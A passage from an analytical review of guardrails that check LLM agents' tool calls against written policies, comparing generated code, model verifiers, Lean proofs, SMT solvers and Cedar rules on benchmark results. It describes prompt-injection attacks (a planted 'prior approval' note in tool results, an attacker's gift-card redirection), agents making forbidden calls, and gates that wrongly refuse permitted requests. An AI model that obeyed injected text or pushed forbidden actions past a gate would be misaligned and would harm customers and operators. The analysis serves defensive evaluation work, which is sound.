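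ToolGuard helped on the refusal tasks, as it had in IBM's experiment, but on the change tasks it reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's successes from 13 to 5. Sonnet already refused almost everything it should have, so the guards could add only one success on the refusal tasks, and Sonnet did worse overall with them. The weaker GPT 5.4-mini did much better overall with ToolGuard, which raised its refusal successes from 9 to 16 and removed its only success on the change tasks.

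ToolGuard's overall gain with GPT 5.4 is on a measure that requires the agent to succeed in all four attempts at a task, but average success per attempt fell from 64.0% to 57.5%. The measure still rose because the guards made the agent succeed or fail on the same tasks each time.

Almost all of PolicyGuard's advantage over an unguarded agent comes from refusals. Across the three agents, it gained 13 refusal tasks and lost none. It gained 7 change tasks and lost 5, a net gain of 2 that could easily be chance. It made almost no difference outside the airline. With GPT 5.4, the number of tasks solved on all four attempts rose from 68 to 69 of 114 in retail and from 22 to 23 of 114 in telecom.

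Kang and colleagues also counted individual refusals. Added up over the three agents, their counts come to:

| | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked in change tasks | 514 of 679 (76%) | 352 of 784 (45%) |
| Calls allowed in refusal tasks | 15 of 34 (44%) | 2 of 37 (5%) |

Calls were labeled by the type of task, not judged individually, so the first row is not a rate of false refusals, nor is the second a rate of missed violations. For example, if an agent tries to book before the customer has said yes, the gate should block the call even though the task requires a booking. The agent can then ask and try again. The task results are better evidence of lasting harm, and they show that ToolGuard's blocks clearly caused more of it.

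Kang and colleagues inspected some PolicyGuard cases. With Gemini as the verifier, PolicyGuard rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" because the customer had not replied with the bare word "yes". The agent succeeded on all four attempts at that task without PolicyGuard, but only once with it. In another task, PolicyGuard required a formal insurance offer to a customer who had already declined insurance.

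PolicyGuard wrongly allowed two calls because its verifier accepted the agent's claims without checking them. In one, the agent claimed that a gift card would cover the price difference, and in the other, that a flight existed on the requested date. The airline's software rejected both calls, so no harm resulted, but it won't always catch such mistakes. A guard that looked up the gift card balance or the flight would have caught them.

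ToolGuard's guards do perform such lookups, querying the database for the facts they need, and these queries don't appear in the record of the run. Kang and colleagues estimate from the guards' source code that there are about 7 to 10 of these hidden read-only calls per run on the change tasks. They don't know how far a guard got before it refused, so for GPT 5.4 the range is roughly 3 to 12. These reads put load on the airline's systems, but with them the guard does not depend on what the agent chose to look up.

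The two papers disagree about whether the guards receive the chat history. Zwerdling and colleagues list it as one of three inputs to every guard, with the arguments and the read-only tools, and say it can be used to check for consent. Kang and colleagues, who worked with the public code, report that the guards receive no chat history. If so, they tested a version that lacks one of the inputs in the published design, and their results do not show how well generated code would perform with the chat history.

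### Which clauses need a reader of the dialogue

Kang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for reading the history. Let A be the proposed call, and let p be the probability that it complies with the policy given both the call and everything that came before. A guard that sees only A has to give the same score to identical calls, whatever preceded them. The lowest mean squared error it can achieve is

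E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history, and the second is the error added by ignoring the history. Suppose two identical booking calls are equally common, one made after a clear yes and the other without confirmation. With the history, p is 1 for the first call and 0 for the second, so the first term is zero and the second, the variance between the calls, is 1/4. Without the history, the best the guard can do is score both at 1/2, and if it has to allow or refuse, it will be wrong half the time.

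The result is correct, but it limits guards that see only the call, and code doesn't have to be one of those. Code can look up a reservation and can read a transcript. So it is useful to ask what each clause requires. Kang and colleagues classify 29 of their 43 requirements as needing the dialogue or an earlier database read, and conclude that about two thirds of the policy is out of reach for guards that see only arguments. Their labels can be broken down further:

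| What the check needs | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The call's arguments | 14 | No more than five passengers; same cabin on every flight |
| A database record | 10 | Payment method is in the customer's profile; basic economy flights can't change; no cancellation after a flown segment |
| The dialogue | 15 | Explicit yes before a change; customer has answered the insurance offer; no bags that the customer did not request |
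| Both | 4 | Cancellation where insurance must cover the customer's reason |

By this count, 24 of the 43 requirements can be checked without reading the dialogue. Kang and colleagues class 29 requirements as beyond the reach of guards that check only a tool call's arguments, but 10 of those need only a database record, which ToolGuard's guards can fetch.

The other 19 vary. One is the rule that the agent may make only one tool call at a time, which a program can check by counting calls, without interpreting the conversation. Of the four grounds for cancellation, only insurance depends on the dialogue, so code can check the other three using the records. Confirmation is harder, but NOMOS's single-use confirmations work without a model.

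Some requirements can't be enforced by a check that runs before a tool call. The agent must not give subjective recommendations or offer compensation that nobody asked for, but it can break both rules in a message to the customer without calling a tool. PolicyGuard's verifier would receive that message at the next state-changing call, after the customer has read it.

### What the verifier costs

Kang and colleagues measured a median delay per passing check of 7.9 seconds with GPT 5.4 and 19.2 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average airline task grew from 32 to 45 seconds with GPT 5.4 and from 68 to 112 seconds with Gemini. Some of the added time is extra conversation after a refusal.

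Yu and colleagues built their own version of the PolicyGuard verifier and compared it with their deterministic NOMOS gate on 250 airline runs. Task success was similar, with a pass^1 of 47.2% for the verifier and 47.6% for the gate. Pass^5 was 38.0% for the verifier and 32.0% for the gate, a difference well within the noise for 50 tasks. Runs with the verifier took 74% longer on average (37.1 seconds against 21.3). The verifier also needed 347 additional model calls, one for each proposed change, while the gate needed none.

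With a verifier model that ran on local hardware, pass^5 dropped to 16.0%, significantly below the gate's score and also below the 20.0% that the same agent scored with no safeguard. Kang and colleagues found a milder effect. With GPT 5.4-mini checking GPT 5.4, the number of tasks solved on all four attempts fell from 29 to 26, still above the unguarded agent's 23, and the median delay fell to 2.6 seconds. A small model from a leading laboratory may therefore be adequate. An organisation that has to keep its customers' conversations on its own machines has fewer models to choose from, so verifier quality is a serious problem for it.

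A verifier is also exposed to prompt injection. Kang and colleagues planted a note in tool results saying that the request had prior approval. On refusal tasks, the guarded agent made a change in 2 of 96 runs, compared with 11 of 96 for the unguarded agent. The verifier did not appear to follow the note in either of those 2 runs. However, it is instructed to trust tool results over the user's claims, and the note arrived in a tool result. The researchers accept that the resistance they observed is specific to this one attack.

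Each team compared its own system with another team's and found that its own did as well or better. ToolGuard did much worse than a verifier on the change tasks, but NOMOS, which is also deterministic, did about as well as one overall, so running without a model is not enough to explain ToolGuard's losses. The missing chat history and bugs in the generated code are likely causes. The agents also differ, and a gate can help Yu and colleagues' small model more than it can help Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nobody has yet run ToolGuard and NOMOS on the same tasks with the same agent.

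### Decision Gate: code for the records, questions for the dialogue

If code is better at dates and balances and a model is better at conversation, a compiler could produce something for each. *Think Before You Act* (2026), from October 2026, describes such a design, called Decision Gate in its title and JevAct in its experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 compiles three things for every tool that changes the database:

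- A Python function that works out facts from the call and earlier tool results, such as the hours since booking, and reports any violation that the records make certain.
- A list of yes-or-no questions about the policy, the conversation and the call.
- A logical formula that combines the answers.

Here is part of the formula for cancelling a reservation:

```
no_flown_segments
and at_least_one_cancel_condition_met
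and user_requested_cancellation
and user_confirmed_cancellation
```

The formula is necessary because the policy offers alternatives. Booking within 24 hours or having a business class cabin is enough, but with a list of independent questions, a "no" to either would count as a violation.

The compiler then reviews up to 16 logged calls that the Python code flagged, uses the policy and the records to decide whether each violation was real, and repairs the code. On held-out airline tasks, this cut the share of correct calls that the code flagged from 11.3% to 1.4%. In one bug, the code read the error message "User not found" as a customer's record. A separate filter removes any question that flags more than a tenth of a tool's logged calls, on the assumption that real violations are rarer than that. It removed 17 of the 86 airline questions. This is risky if the logged agent often breaks a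 particular rule, because the filter would then discard the question that checks for it, which is the one needed most.

At run time, a small decision model called Kev answers the questions by returning a probability for each answer rather than text. The gate counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less. If the code finds a violation or the formula is false, the agent gets the reasons and a chance to revise.

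Several of these choices reduce false refusals but let more violations through. An uncertain answer counts as a yes, and a missing record or a crash in the Python code counts as no violation. The agent is also limited to two revisions, after which its next proposal goes through without a check, so an agent that keeps proposing a forbidden cancellation will eventually get it. Decision Gate therefore helps an agent that is trying to comply, but an organisation that needs a clause to hold without exception would have to change what happens after the second revision.

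On the 50 airline tasks, the results were mixed. With the gate, the number of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs rose for four agents and fell for two. GPT-4.1 gained five tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 gained two, while gpt-oss-20b lost two. An ablation with GPT-4.1 gives some idea of what each part contributes:

| Setup | Airline tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No gate | 50.0% |
| Every change flagged once, without a check | 50.0% |
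| Questions only | 57.1% |
| Python checks only | 68.0% |
| Both | 72.0% |

Most of the gain came from the code. Adding the questions to it increased the number of successful tasks by two out of 50, and even that gain is uncertain because each figure comes from a single trial. The placebo in the second row tests whether agents improve simply because something makes them think again. GPT-4.1 did not, but gpt-oss-120b did in a later experiment, where flagging every change a single time raised its success in all three runs by as much as the full gate did.

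In telecom, all eight agents improved, and the share of tasks Claude Opus 4.6 solved in all three runs rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. Much of this probably comes from another compiled check, which stops the agent from handing the customer to a human while required troubleshooting steps remain. It covers the kind of failure that ToolGuard's guards can't detect, where the agent doesn't take an action it should. But the gain disappeared when a different model played the customer, with a change of −1.8 points (confidence interval −7.9 to +4.4).

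*Think Before You Act* also reports a test on 260 labelled airline calls, of which 101 were wrong. Kev's answers flagged 32 of the wrong calls and only 2 of the 159 correct ones. Some wrong calls were missed because of the cautious 5% threshold. But even correct answers to every compiled question would not have flagged 42 of the wrong calls, because in those the agent did something that the policy allows but the customer had not asked for.

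## VeriGuard and LeanGuard: compiled policies with machine-checked proofs

ToolGuard tests its generated code on examples, so it misses any bug that no example triggers. A proof can cover every possible input. It needs a formal specification, a statement in logic of what the code must do, and a verifier program then checks that the code always meets it. VeriGuard does this for each rule that a model writes, while LeanGuard does it once, for the engine that applies all the rules.

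### VeriGuard: proving one function

As an example of what an operator might ask for, Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, give the request "The agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses." Their system, built at Google, takes such a request through these steps:

1. **Generation.** A model writes a Python function that allows or denies an action and gives a reason. It also lists the arguments the function needs, in this case the recipients. A separate prompt has the model state the rule as a set of if-then constraints.
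2. **Clarification.** A model looks for ambiguities and hidden assumptions in those constraints. For the email rule, it might ask whether a subsidiary's addresses count as company addresses, or whether the rule covers people in copy. The user answers. If no user is available, a model picks the most plausible reading.
3. **Testing.** A model writes tests for ordinary, boundary and invalid inputs, and revises the function until it passes them.
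4. **Proof.** A model turns the constraints into a contract, and a verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the function meets it. Nagini is a static verifier, meaning that it analyses the code without running it.

A contract consists of preconditions and postconditions. Here a precondition is something the function may assume about its inputs, not a condition that blocks a tool call. A postcondition must be true of the result. The usual notation is

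{precondition} function {postcondition}

which means that if the precondition is true when the function starts, the function finishes and the postcondition is then true.

Suppose the model's first draft for the email rule looks like this, in simplified and invented form:

```
# precondition:  recipients is a non-empty list
# postcondition: the result is True exactly when every
#                recipient is at example.com

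def policy(recipients):
    return domain(recipients[0]) == "example.com"
```

The draft checks only the first recipient. A test with a single outside address would pass, but the proof fails, and the verifier can return a counterexample such as `["ann@example.com", "bob@rival.com"]`. The function returns True for this list, whereas the contract requires False. The model receives the counterexample and rewrites the function:

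```
def policy(recipients):
    for r in recipients:
        if domain(r) != "example.com":
            return False
    return True
```

This version meets the contract for lists of any length. The repair loop ends when the proof succeeds or after a set number of attempts, so an operator needs to know which happened.

The proved function takes a list of recipients, which a language model extracts at run time from the agent's input, output and context. In one of the paper's prompts, the user asks the agent to email two people but gives an address for only one and a name for the other. The second address appears only in the agent's output, so the model has to use both the input and the output to build the list. If it overlooks an outside address, the function receives only company addresses and correctly returns True, and the email goes out. The proof remains valid because it covers only the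 function, not its inputs. The text the model reads may also contain an attacker's instructions.

Many rules don't need this step, because a tool call already lists its arguments in a structured form. In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) describe a system that checks an agent's reasoning and tool calls while the agent works. The system reads the arguments directly from the call, and they found no errors in 14,587 calls. A small model extracted other values, such as phone numbers, from users' messages, also without error in 398 cases. They caution that other domains may be harder.

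### What the VeriGuard experiments found

Miculicich and colleagues first used Agent Security Bench, which attacks agents in ten settings through prompt injection, poisoned memory and hidden triggers. They compared VeriGuard with several defences, including a guardrail model that receives the same information and judges compliance directly, without generating code. Both reduced attack success to 0% with every agent model, so they differ only in how many of the original tasks the agent still completed:

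| Agent's model | Attack success, no defence | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, guardrail model | Tasks completed, VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 42.1% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 43.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 89.0% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

These are averages over four types of attack. VeriGuard clearly did better than the guardrail model, but the proofs may have contributed little. In an ablation with Gemini 2.5 Flash, generating the policy function cut the attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%, and the clarification and testing steps brought it to zero before the verifier ran. The benchmark therefore can't show that a proof prevented any attack.

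How VeriGuard responds to a violation probably matters more. In its best configuration, it halts the tool call, tells the agent which policy the call would break and asks for a new plan. With the halt alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 44.6% of tasks, not far above the guardrail model's 40.2%. With the explanation alone, it completed 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded because the agent could still make the call. The description of the guardrail baseline doesn't specify whether its agent also received an explanation, so some of VeriGuard's advantage may come from better feedback.

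VeriGuard also ran GuardAgent's two access-control tests. It made no errors on the hospital questions. On the web tasks with GPT-4o, it had a recall of 99.0% and a precision of 91.3%. If half of the tasks were violations, as in GuardAgent's own experiment, VeriGuard missed about 1 violation in 100 and refused about 9 of every 100 permitted tasks. GuardAgent, using the older GPT-4, had missed 20 violations in 100 but refused no permitted tasks. AGrail, which keeps a memory of safety checks and has a model apply them, was more accurate than VeriGuard when both used GPT-4o (98.4% against 95.1%).

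Miculicich and colleagues argue that recall matters more for security. This is reasonable where a single leak would do serious harm, but an airline that refused 9% of valid requests would soon get complaints. A proof doesn't rule out these errors, since they can come from a misread rule or a wrongly extracted argument.

### LeanGuard: proving the gate

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) expresses policies in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A person can write a program in Lean, state a theorem about it, and have a small trusted core check the proof.

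Each LeanGuard policy has three kinds of rule. A permit places a tool in the class of allowed actions, a requirement adds a condition that must also hold, and a forbid blocks an action outright. The gate decides as follows:

```
allow  if and only if
    at least one permit holds
    and every applicable requirement holds
    and no applicable forbid holds
    and no rule fails with an error
```

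The last line deals with missing facts. If an order's status is missing, a poorly written evaluator might treat "the order has shipped" as false. LeanGuard instead treats the missing status as an error and refuses the call.

Rules can also refer to the past. PREVIOUS means that a condition was true at the preceding relevant event, ONCE means that it was true at some earlier point, and SINCE means that it has held ever since some event. A rule can limit these operators to a time window or to events about the same customer or order. For example, "The agent must read an order before changing it" becomes a ONCE condition over the events for that order, so reading a different order doesn't satisfy it.

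Before deciding whether to allow a tool call, LeanGuard uses ordinary software to take a snapshot of the database, validate the call's arguments and work out the facts that the rules need. It never treats text in a tool's output as evidence. In the paper's example, a planted note leads a retail agent to try to charge the price difference for an exchange to an attacker's gift card without asking the customer. LeanGuard refuses the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange.

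In LeanGuard, a confirmation can be used only once, for one exact action with its arguments and the current state of the database. LeanGuard also records each approved call before the tool runs, so the agent can't simply repeat a single-use operation if the connection fails and it's unclear whether the call went through.

Sankar and colleagues prove that, for every possible history, the code that evaluates rules returns true exactly when the history satisfies the formula under a separate mathematical definition of the policy language. They extend this result to the whole decision above, including the error condition. So if the snapshot reflects the real database and every consequential call passes through the gate, the agent can't execute a call that the Lean policy denies. Lean checks the proofs when it builds the policy, so no proving is needed while the agent is running.

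For τ²-bench, a model drafted the rules from the written policies, and people reviewed and corrected them. The 45 rules cover 43 tools in 583 lines of Lean. The airline policy accounts for only 14 of the rules but 288 of the lines.

### LeanGuard's results

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks. One version of the gate returned only a notice that the agent's call had not run. The other also returned the broken rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm.

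| | No gate | LeanGuard, bare refusal | LeanGuard, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which a call forbidden by the Lean policy took effect | at least 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs a model judge flagged as breaking the written policy | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Retail tasks completed | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline tasks completed | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
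| Telecom tasks completed | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |

The 0% holds by construction, as the paper notes, because the gate measures compliance with the same rules it enforces. The unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database, in 28 of 1,390 runs. The true count may be higher because a replay can't check whether the customer consented.

With feedback, the overall drop in task success was not statistically significant, but success in retail fell by 7.9 percentage points. In a repeat with one model and four runs per task, retail success fell even more, from 86.9% to 75.0%.

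The gate stopped 1,702 calls in the two guarded conditions, and many of these would have done no harm. In 534 cases, a telecom agent tried to use tools that are on the customer's phone and not available to the agent. Another 72 stops came from faults in how LeanGuard's software handles price precision. The gate stopped 164 calls only because of two rules that are stricter than the benchmark's policy, one of which limits how often an order can be modified. These 164 stops, about a tenth of the total, count as false refusals under the written policy. The modification limit may explain part of the retail loss, but Sankar and colleagues did not test the gate without it.

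On DTap, a set of attack scenarios, LeanGuard with feedback cut the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents had no permission to write data, and the share of legitimate tasks they completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The exception was telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely need to write data. Their success rate stayed at about 75%, while that of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. In the 289 attacks that still succeeded across DTap, LeanGuard allowed no call that changed data. The harm was in the agent's text, such as a misreported bill or a request for card details under a false pretext.

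### Repairing a refused call

Feedback reduced repeated attempts. Blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the number of refused actions that the agent later carried out properly rose from 34 to 48.

Lean can also search for the correction itself. It tries a short list of permitted edits to the refused call and returns the first that it can prove the policy allows. Suppose an account has spent 60 of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more. The search can reduce the amount to 40 if the task allows a smaller amount.

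Sankar and colleagues replayed 1,613 refusals from τ²-bench. Only 252 were due to a wrong argument value, and the search found a provable correction for 88 of these, in a median time of two milliseconds. Of the corrections, 64 changed the destination of a refund to the original payment method, and 18 changed the payment for a flight change from a travel certificate to a card.

This happened after the runs had finished, so no agent received a correction. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the corrected call on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. The corrections are therefore plausible, but the comparison doesn't show that supplying them would have made the other tasks succeed. A proof that the policy allows a refund to the original card also doesn't show that the customer wants the refund on that card.

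### Solving the constraints at each call

*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) uses a solver while the agent is running. With human guidance, a model translates the tool policies into constraints in SMT-LIB, a standard language for SMT solvers like the one in Progent. The constraints refer to a tool call's arguments and facts the agent can observe. When the agent proposes a call, the gate uses the Z3 solver to check it against the constraints and blocks the call if it violates them. Winston and colleagues report that this reduced policy violations on τ-bench while maintaining overall task accuracy.

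Constraints of this kind are easier to inspect than generated Python, since they have no loops and their order doesn't matter. But a solver can't repair a bad translation. Suppose a model turns "customers can cancel within 24 hours of booking" into this:

```
hours_since_booking <= 24  IMPLIES  may_cancel
```

If a customer asks to cancel after 120 hours, the condition on the left is false, so `may_cancel` can be true without contradicting the constraint. A gate that blocks only contradictions will allow the cancellation. In ordinary English, the clause suggests that cancellation is not allowed after 24 hours unless another ground applies. Z3 would solve the formula correctly every time, but the formula omits this restriction.

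### A verified rule and a faithful rule

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) contains an example of the opposite mistake. It has an agent write a plan before acting, and uses the verifier Dafny to prove that every path through the plan complies with formal rules. A separate monitor checks each call at run time. The paper illustrates this with two airline rules: the agent must check that the customer has flown no segment, and it may cancel only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours.

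The agent's first plan looks up the reservation, calculates its age, and cancels if it is at most 24 hours old. Dafny rejects this plan because it doesn't check whether any segments have been flown. Once the agent adds that check, the plan complies with both rules. But the two rules leave out the τ²-bench policy's other grounds for cancellation, so a plan that Dafny had proved correct would refuse to cancel for a business-class customer who booked last week.

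He and colleagues presumably simplified the policy for the illustration, but their real specifications had errors too. A model drafted the formulas for three benchmarks, and the researchers then went through each policy clause by clause to check that every enforceable rule on state-changing calls had a formula. While auditing their results, they still had to correct some formulas that misstated the policy and add others that were missing. The final sets contain 98 formulas, and the reported 100% conformance means that no run broke these final versions.

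The LeanGuard audit found omissions of the same kind. The model judge flagged 88 runs with feedback, although the Lean policy had allowed every executed call in them. In some, the judge was wrong. For example, it flagged 18 roaming activations because it didn't have access to the record showing that the customer's line was abroad. In others, the Lean policy had no rule for the requirement the judge cited, such as the limit on a customer's cumulative data top-ups. In a smaller group, the model that simulated the confirmation screen had recorded consent incorrectly, for instance by omitting the customer's payment limit.

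The researchers mostly accept this objection. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the soundness of VeriGuard's proofs depends on the user checking the generated constraints. The clarification step helps the user do this, but when a model answers the questions in the user's place, nobody has checked the constraints. Sankar and colleagues claim only that LeanGuard enforces the reviewed Lean policy, and they list drafting errors among the things their proofs can't catch.

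Bhat and colleagues try to reduce how much a person has to review. In one version of interwhen, a model writes a specification in Lean, then the code that checks the agent, then a proof that the code matches the specification. A person then needs to check only the specification against the policy. On τ²-bench telecom tasks, with the agent working alone from information supplied in advance, agents with these checks scored 83.77%, compared with 87.70% with human-validated Python checks and 32.17% with no checks.

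This is a good answer when the specification is much simpler than the code. LeanGuard's evaluator has to handle time windows, histories and errors, while its specification is a short definition of a few operators. For a typical policy rule, the specification and the code are closer in complexity. The contract in the email example nearly repeats the function, so it takes about as much effort to review, and a model that misreads the request can make the same mistake in both. Cedar's analyser for permission policies can't detect a misreading of the prose either.

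The interwhen results also show the limits of a perfectly faithful translation. Rules from the written telecom policy alone raised the score only from 32.17% to 42.11%. Adding rules based on failures in a small set of recorded runs raised it to 71.10%, and most of the remaining gain came from a check that the agent had made all the calls the task required. One gap in the policy was that it allowed data top-ups of up to 2 GB, while the benchmark expected exactly 2 GB. A gate that required exactly 2 GB would score better but would refuse a 1 GB top-up that the written policy permits. A company that wants exactly 2 GB should change the policy and compile it again. Otherwise, its staff will follow a different rule from the one the gate enforces.

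## Cedar and Dogwood: permission policies generated from plain English

Few people in a compliance department can check a rule written in Python or Lean. Cedar, a language for writing permissions, is much easier to read. Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed it to control who may do what in an application, and released it as open source. AWS also sells a service that allows or blocks agents' tool calls according to Cedar rules, and can generate those rules from English. The service left preview in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

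### One refund rule

The product's manual includes AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, in which a company wants one account, `refund-agent`, to be able to process refunds of less than $500. The generated rule looks like this, with the long resource names shortened:

```
permit(
  principal is OAuthUser,
  action == "process_refund",
  resource == "refund-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" &&
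  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, in this case a signed-in user. The action is the tool call. The resource is what the request acts on, here the gateway to the refund tool. The condition after `when` tests the user's name and the call's `amount` argument.

Cedar is default-deny, so it refuses any request that no `permit` rule matches. A `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`. Suppose the company also forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old, a rule that appears in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. With only these two rules, `refund-agent` gets the following decisions:

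| Request | `permit` matches | `forbid` matches | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $300 on a 10-day-old order | Yes | No | Allow |
| Refund $500 on a 10-day-old order | No | No | Refuse |
| Refund $300 on a 120-day-old order | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Look up an order | No | No | Refuse |

The model can't alter the user's name, which comes from the sign-in token, but it writes the tool's arguments. Letting the model write the refund amount is harmless, because the tool pays out the same number that the gate checked. But the order date is also an argument in AWS's example, so an agent that enters last week's date for a six-month-old order will get past the 90-day rule unless the refund tool checks the date itself.

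The airline's cancellation rule is a worse fit. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a rule of this basic type depends on who is making the current request, which tool and resource they want to use, and the arguments they supply. If the request contains only a reservation ID, such a rule can't tell a business-class booking from an uninsured economy one.

### How AgentCore turns English into Cedar

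The gate is called AgentCore Gateway. It works with tools described in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for telling a model what each tool does and which arguments it takes. AWS describes the compilation as a loop:

1. A language model translates the administrator's English into Cedar.
2. Ordinary software builds a schema from the MCP descriptions, listing each tool and its arguments. Cedar checks the policy against it. If the tool's argument is `amount`, a rule about `refund_total` fails.
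3. A program called Cedar Analysis turns the policy into a mathematical formula and looks for signs of a mistake.
4. The errors guide a corrected translation.

One of AWS's faulty examples permits a refund when the customer's tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum". No customer has both tiers, so the rule never permits a refund. The writer meant "or". Another example permits a discount if the order is for at least 100 units or for fewer than 100, which covers every order.

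Cedar Analysis can also compare rules. It can detect, for example, that a rule permitting gold customers' refunds below $100 has no effect if another rule forbids gold and platinum customers' refunds below $500. When somebody edits a rule, it can check whether the new version allows more than the old one. AWS's example is a discount on orders of at least 50 units, except for limited-edition products. An editor narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 units. The new rule has one more condition and looks stricter, but it allows an order for 73 limited-edition units, which the old version refused.

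The schema checks always run. According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, the logical checks on a policy that someone adds directly run only in `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS` mode. AWS also describes a `LOG_ONLY` mode, in which the gate computes each decision but doesn't enforce it. This seems an easy way to find false refusals before they affect customers, though someone still has to review the log and decide which refusals were wrong.

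None of these checks would detect an extra zero. If the model wrote `amount < 5000` instead of `amount < 500`, the rule would still fit the schema, allow some refunds and refuse others, and conflict with no other rule. The rule could also use the wrong units. If the refund tool takes amounts in cents, `amount < 500` limits refunds to less than $5.

AWS therefore asks administrators to write very precise English. They should replace "when the amount is reasonable" with a figure, add brackets to "A or B and C", and include every condition. The last of these is hard to automate, since the software cannot identify a condition the writer left out. As with Langflow's self-contained statements, a person does much of the translation before the model begins.

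AWS claims that the feedback loop significantly improves the accuracy of the generated policies, but it gives no figures, so outsiders can't assess the claim. Accuracy matters more than AWS's claims about speed, which are plausible because Cedar has no loops. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) claims that the gate doesn't slow agents down, and *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* reports that application developers typically see delays of less than a millisecond.

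### A medical policy in Cedar

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), who all work at the company Sondera, describe a similar compiler in more detail in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*. Their software builds a Cedar schema from the tool definitions. Gemini 3 Pro then writes rules from the schema, the tool definitions, the agent's instructions and the policy documents. A deterministic critic uses Cedar's own tools to find syntax errors, names missing from the schema, rules with no effect and contradictory rules. It can send the rules back up to three times.

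A model critic then uses a scoring rubric to compare the rules with the prose. The critic is Gemini 2.5 Flash, run once as judge and once as verifier. This comparison is the only automatic step that deals with meaning, and Mondl and colleagues don't report how often the critic's verdicts are right.

Mondl and colleagues tested the compiler on MedAgentBench. It has no safety policy of its own, so they used one from an earlier study by Hong and colleagues, *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents* (2026). Hong and colleagues had drafted the policy with GPT-5.2, expanded it to 88 rules through a hazard analysis, and turned 23 of those into code by hand. Mondl and colleagues say their Cedar rules cover more of the 88, but they don't say how many.

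Their final rule set also includes restrictions that they had Claude Opus 4.7 copy from the code of Hong and colleagues' tool server, to make the comparison fair. Of the 39 `forbid` rules printed in their appendix, 20 come from that code and 19 from the policy.

They then replayed recorded runs through the rules. The runs came from three setups. In one the agent sent raw web requests to the records system, in another it used typed tools, and in the last it used typed tools with Hong and colleagues' hand-coded guardrails. These are the results for ordinary tasks, without an attacker:

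| Setup | Runs blocked | Runs that attempted a write | Of those, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web requests | 91 of 300 | 89 | 89 (100%) |
| Typed tools | 173 of 300 | 84 | 79 (94.0%) |
| Typed tools with hand-coded guardrails | 167 of 300 | 86 | 85 (98.8%) |

Cedar also blocked all 99 adversarial runs that attempted a write.

Hong and colleagues counted 39%, 23% and 0% of the ordinary runs in these setups as unsafe. Mondl and colleagues attribute the higher Cedar figures to wider coverage of the policy. That may be part of the reason, but a gate that refused every write would score 100% on the same measure. They say they evaluated coverage and not the agent's usefulness, so the table doesn't show how many legitimate tasks the rules would have ruined.

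Their totals contradict their further claim that the rules can't block a run without a write. With typed tools, Cedar blocked 173 runs, but only 84 runs contained a write, so it must have blocked at least 89 read-only runs, about two in five of them.

### How many of the blocks were false refusals?

The appendix lists how often each rule fired. One call can break several rules, so there are more firings than refused calls. These are the ten most active:

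| Rule | Firings | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the patient's identity before a write | 416 | Policy |
| Get the user's confirmation before a write | 416 | Policy |
| Stop after a tool error | 346 | Policy |
| A service request must have the priority "stat" (immediate) | 280 | Server code |
| Retrieve the patient's data before a write | 175 | Server code |
| No backdating unless the user asks for it | 174 | Policy |
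| No retry of a failed write | 173 | Policy |
| An observation must have an issue date | 149 | Server code |
| No lookup of more than 50 results | 139 | Policy |
| No duplicate of an earlier write | 89 | Policy |

The top two rules have the same count because both test a flag called `pending_write_confirmed`. Python code outside Cedar reads the run and sets this flag to true when the agent has restated the patient's record number and date of birth and the user has confirmed in their latest turn. The 832 firings therefore come from one test, which nearly every attempted write seems to have failed.

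The policy requires confirmation, so refusing the write was correct if the agent never asked for it. In live use the agent could then have asked and tried again, but it isn't clear that the recorded runs included anyone who could answer. The flag also appears to be stricter than the policy. The policy clause accepts the patient's name and date of birth, but the comments in the rule file describe a test for the record number and date of birth. The rule would still refuse an agent that restated the name and date of birth and got a clear yes.

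Other rules depart from the policy more clearly. The urgency clause forbids the agent to mark a request as stat unless the user has said so, but the rule from the server code refuses any priority except stat. Since the rule set enforces both, an agent can place a routine order only by leaving the priority blank. Under the written policy, any call refused only because it was not stat is a false refusal.

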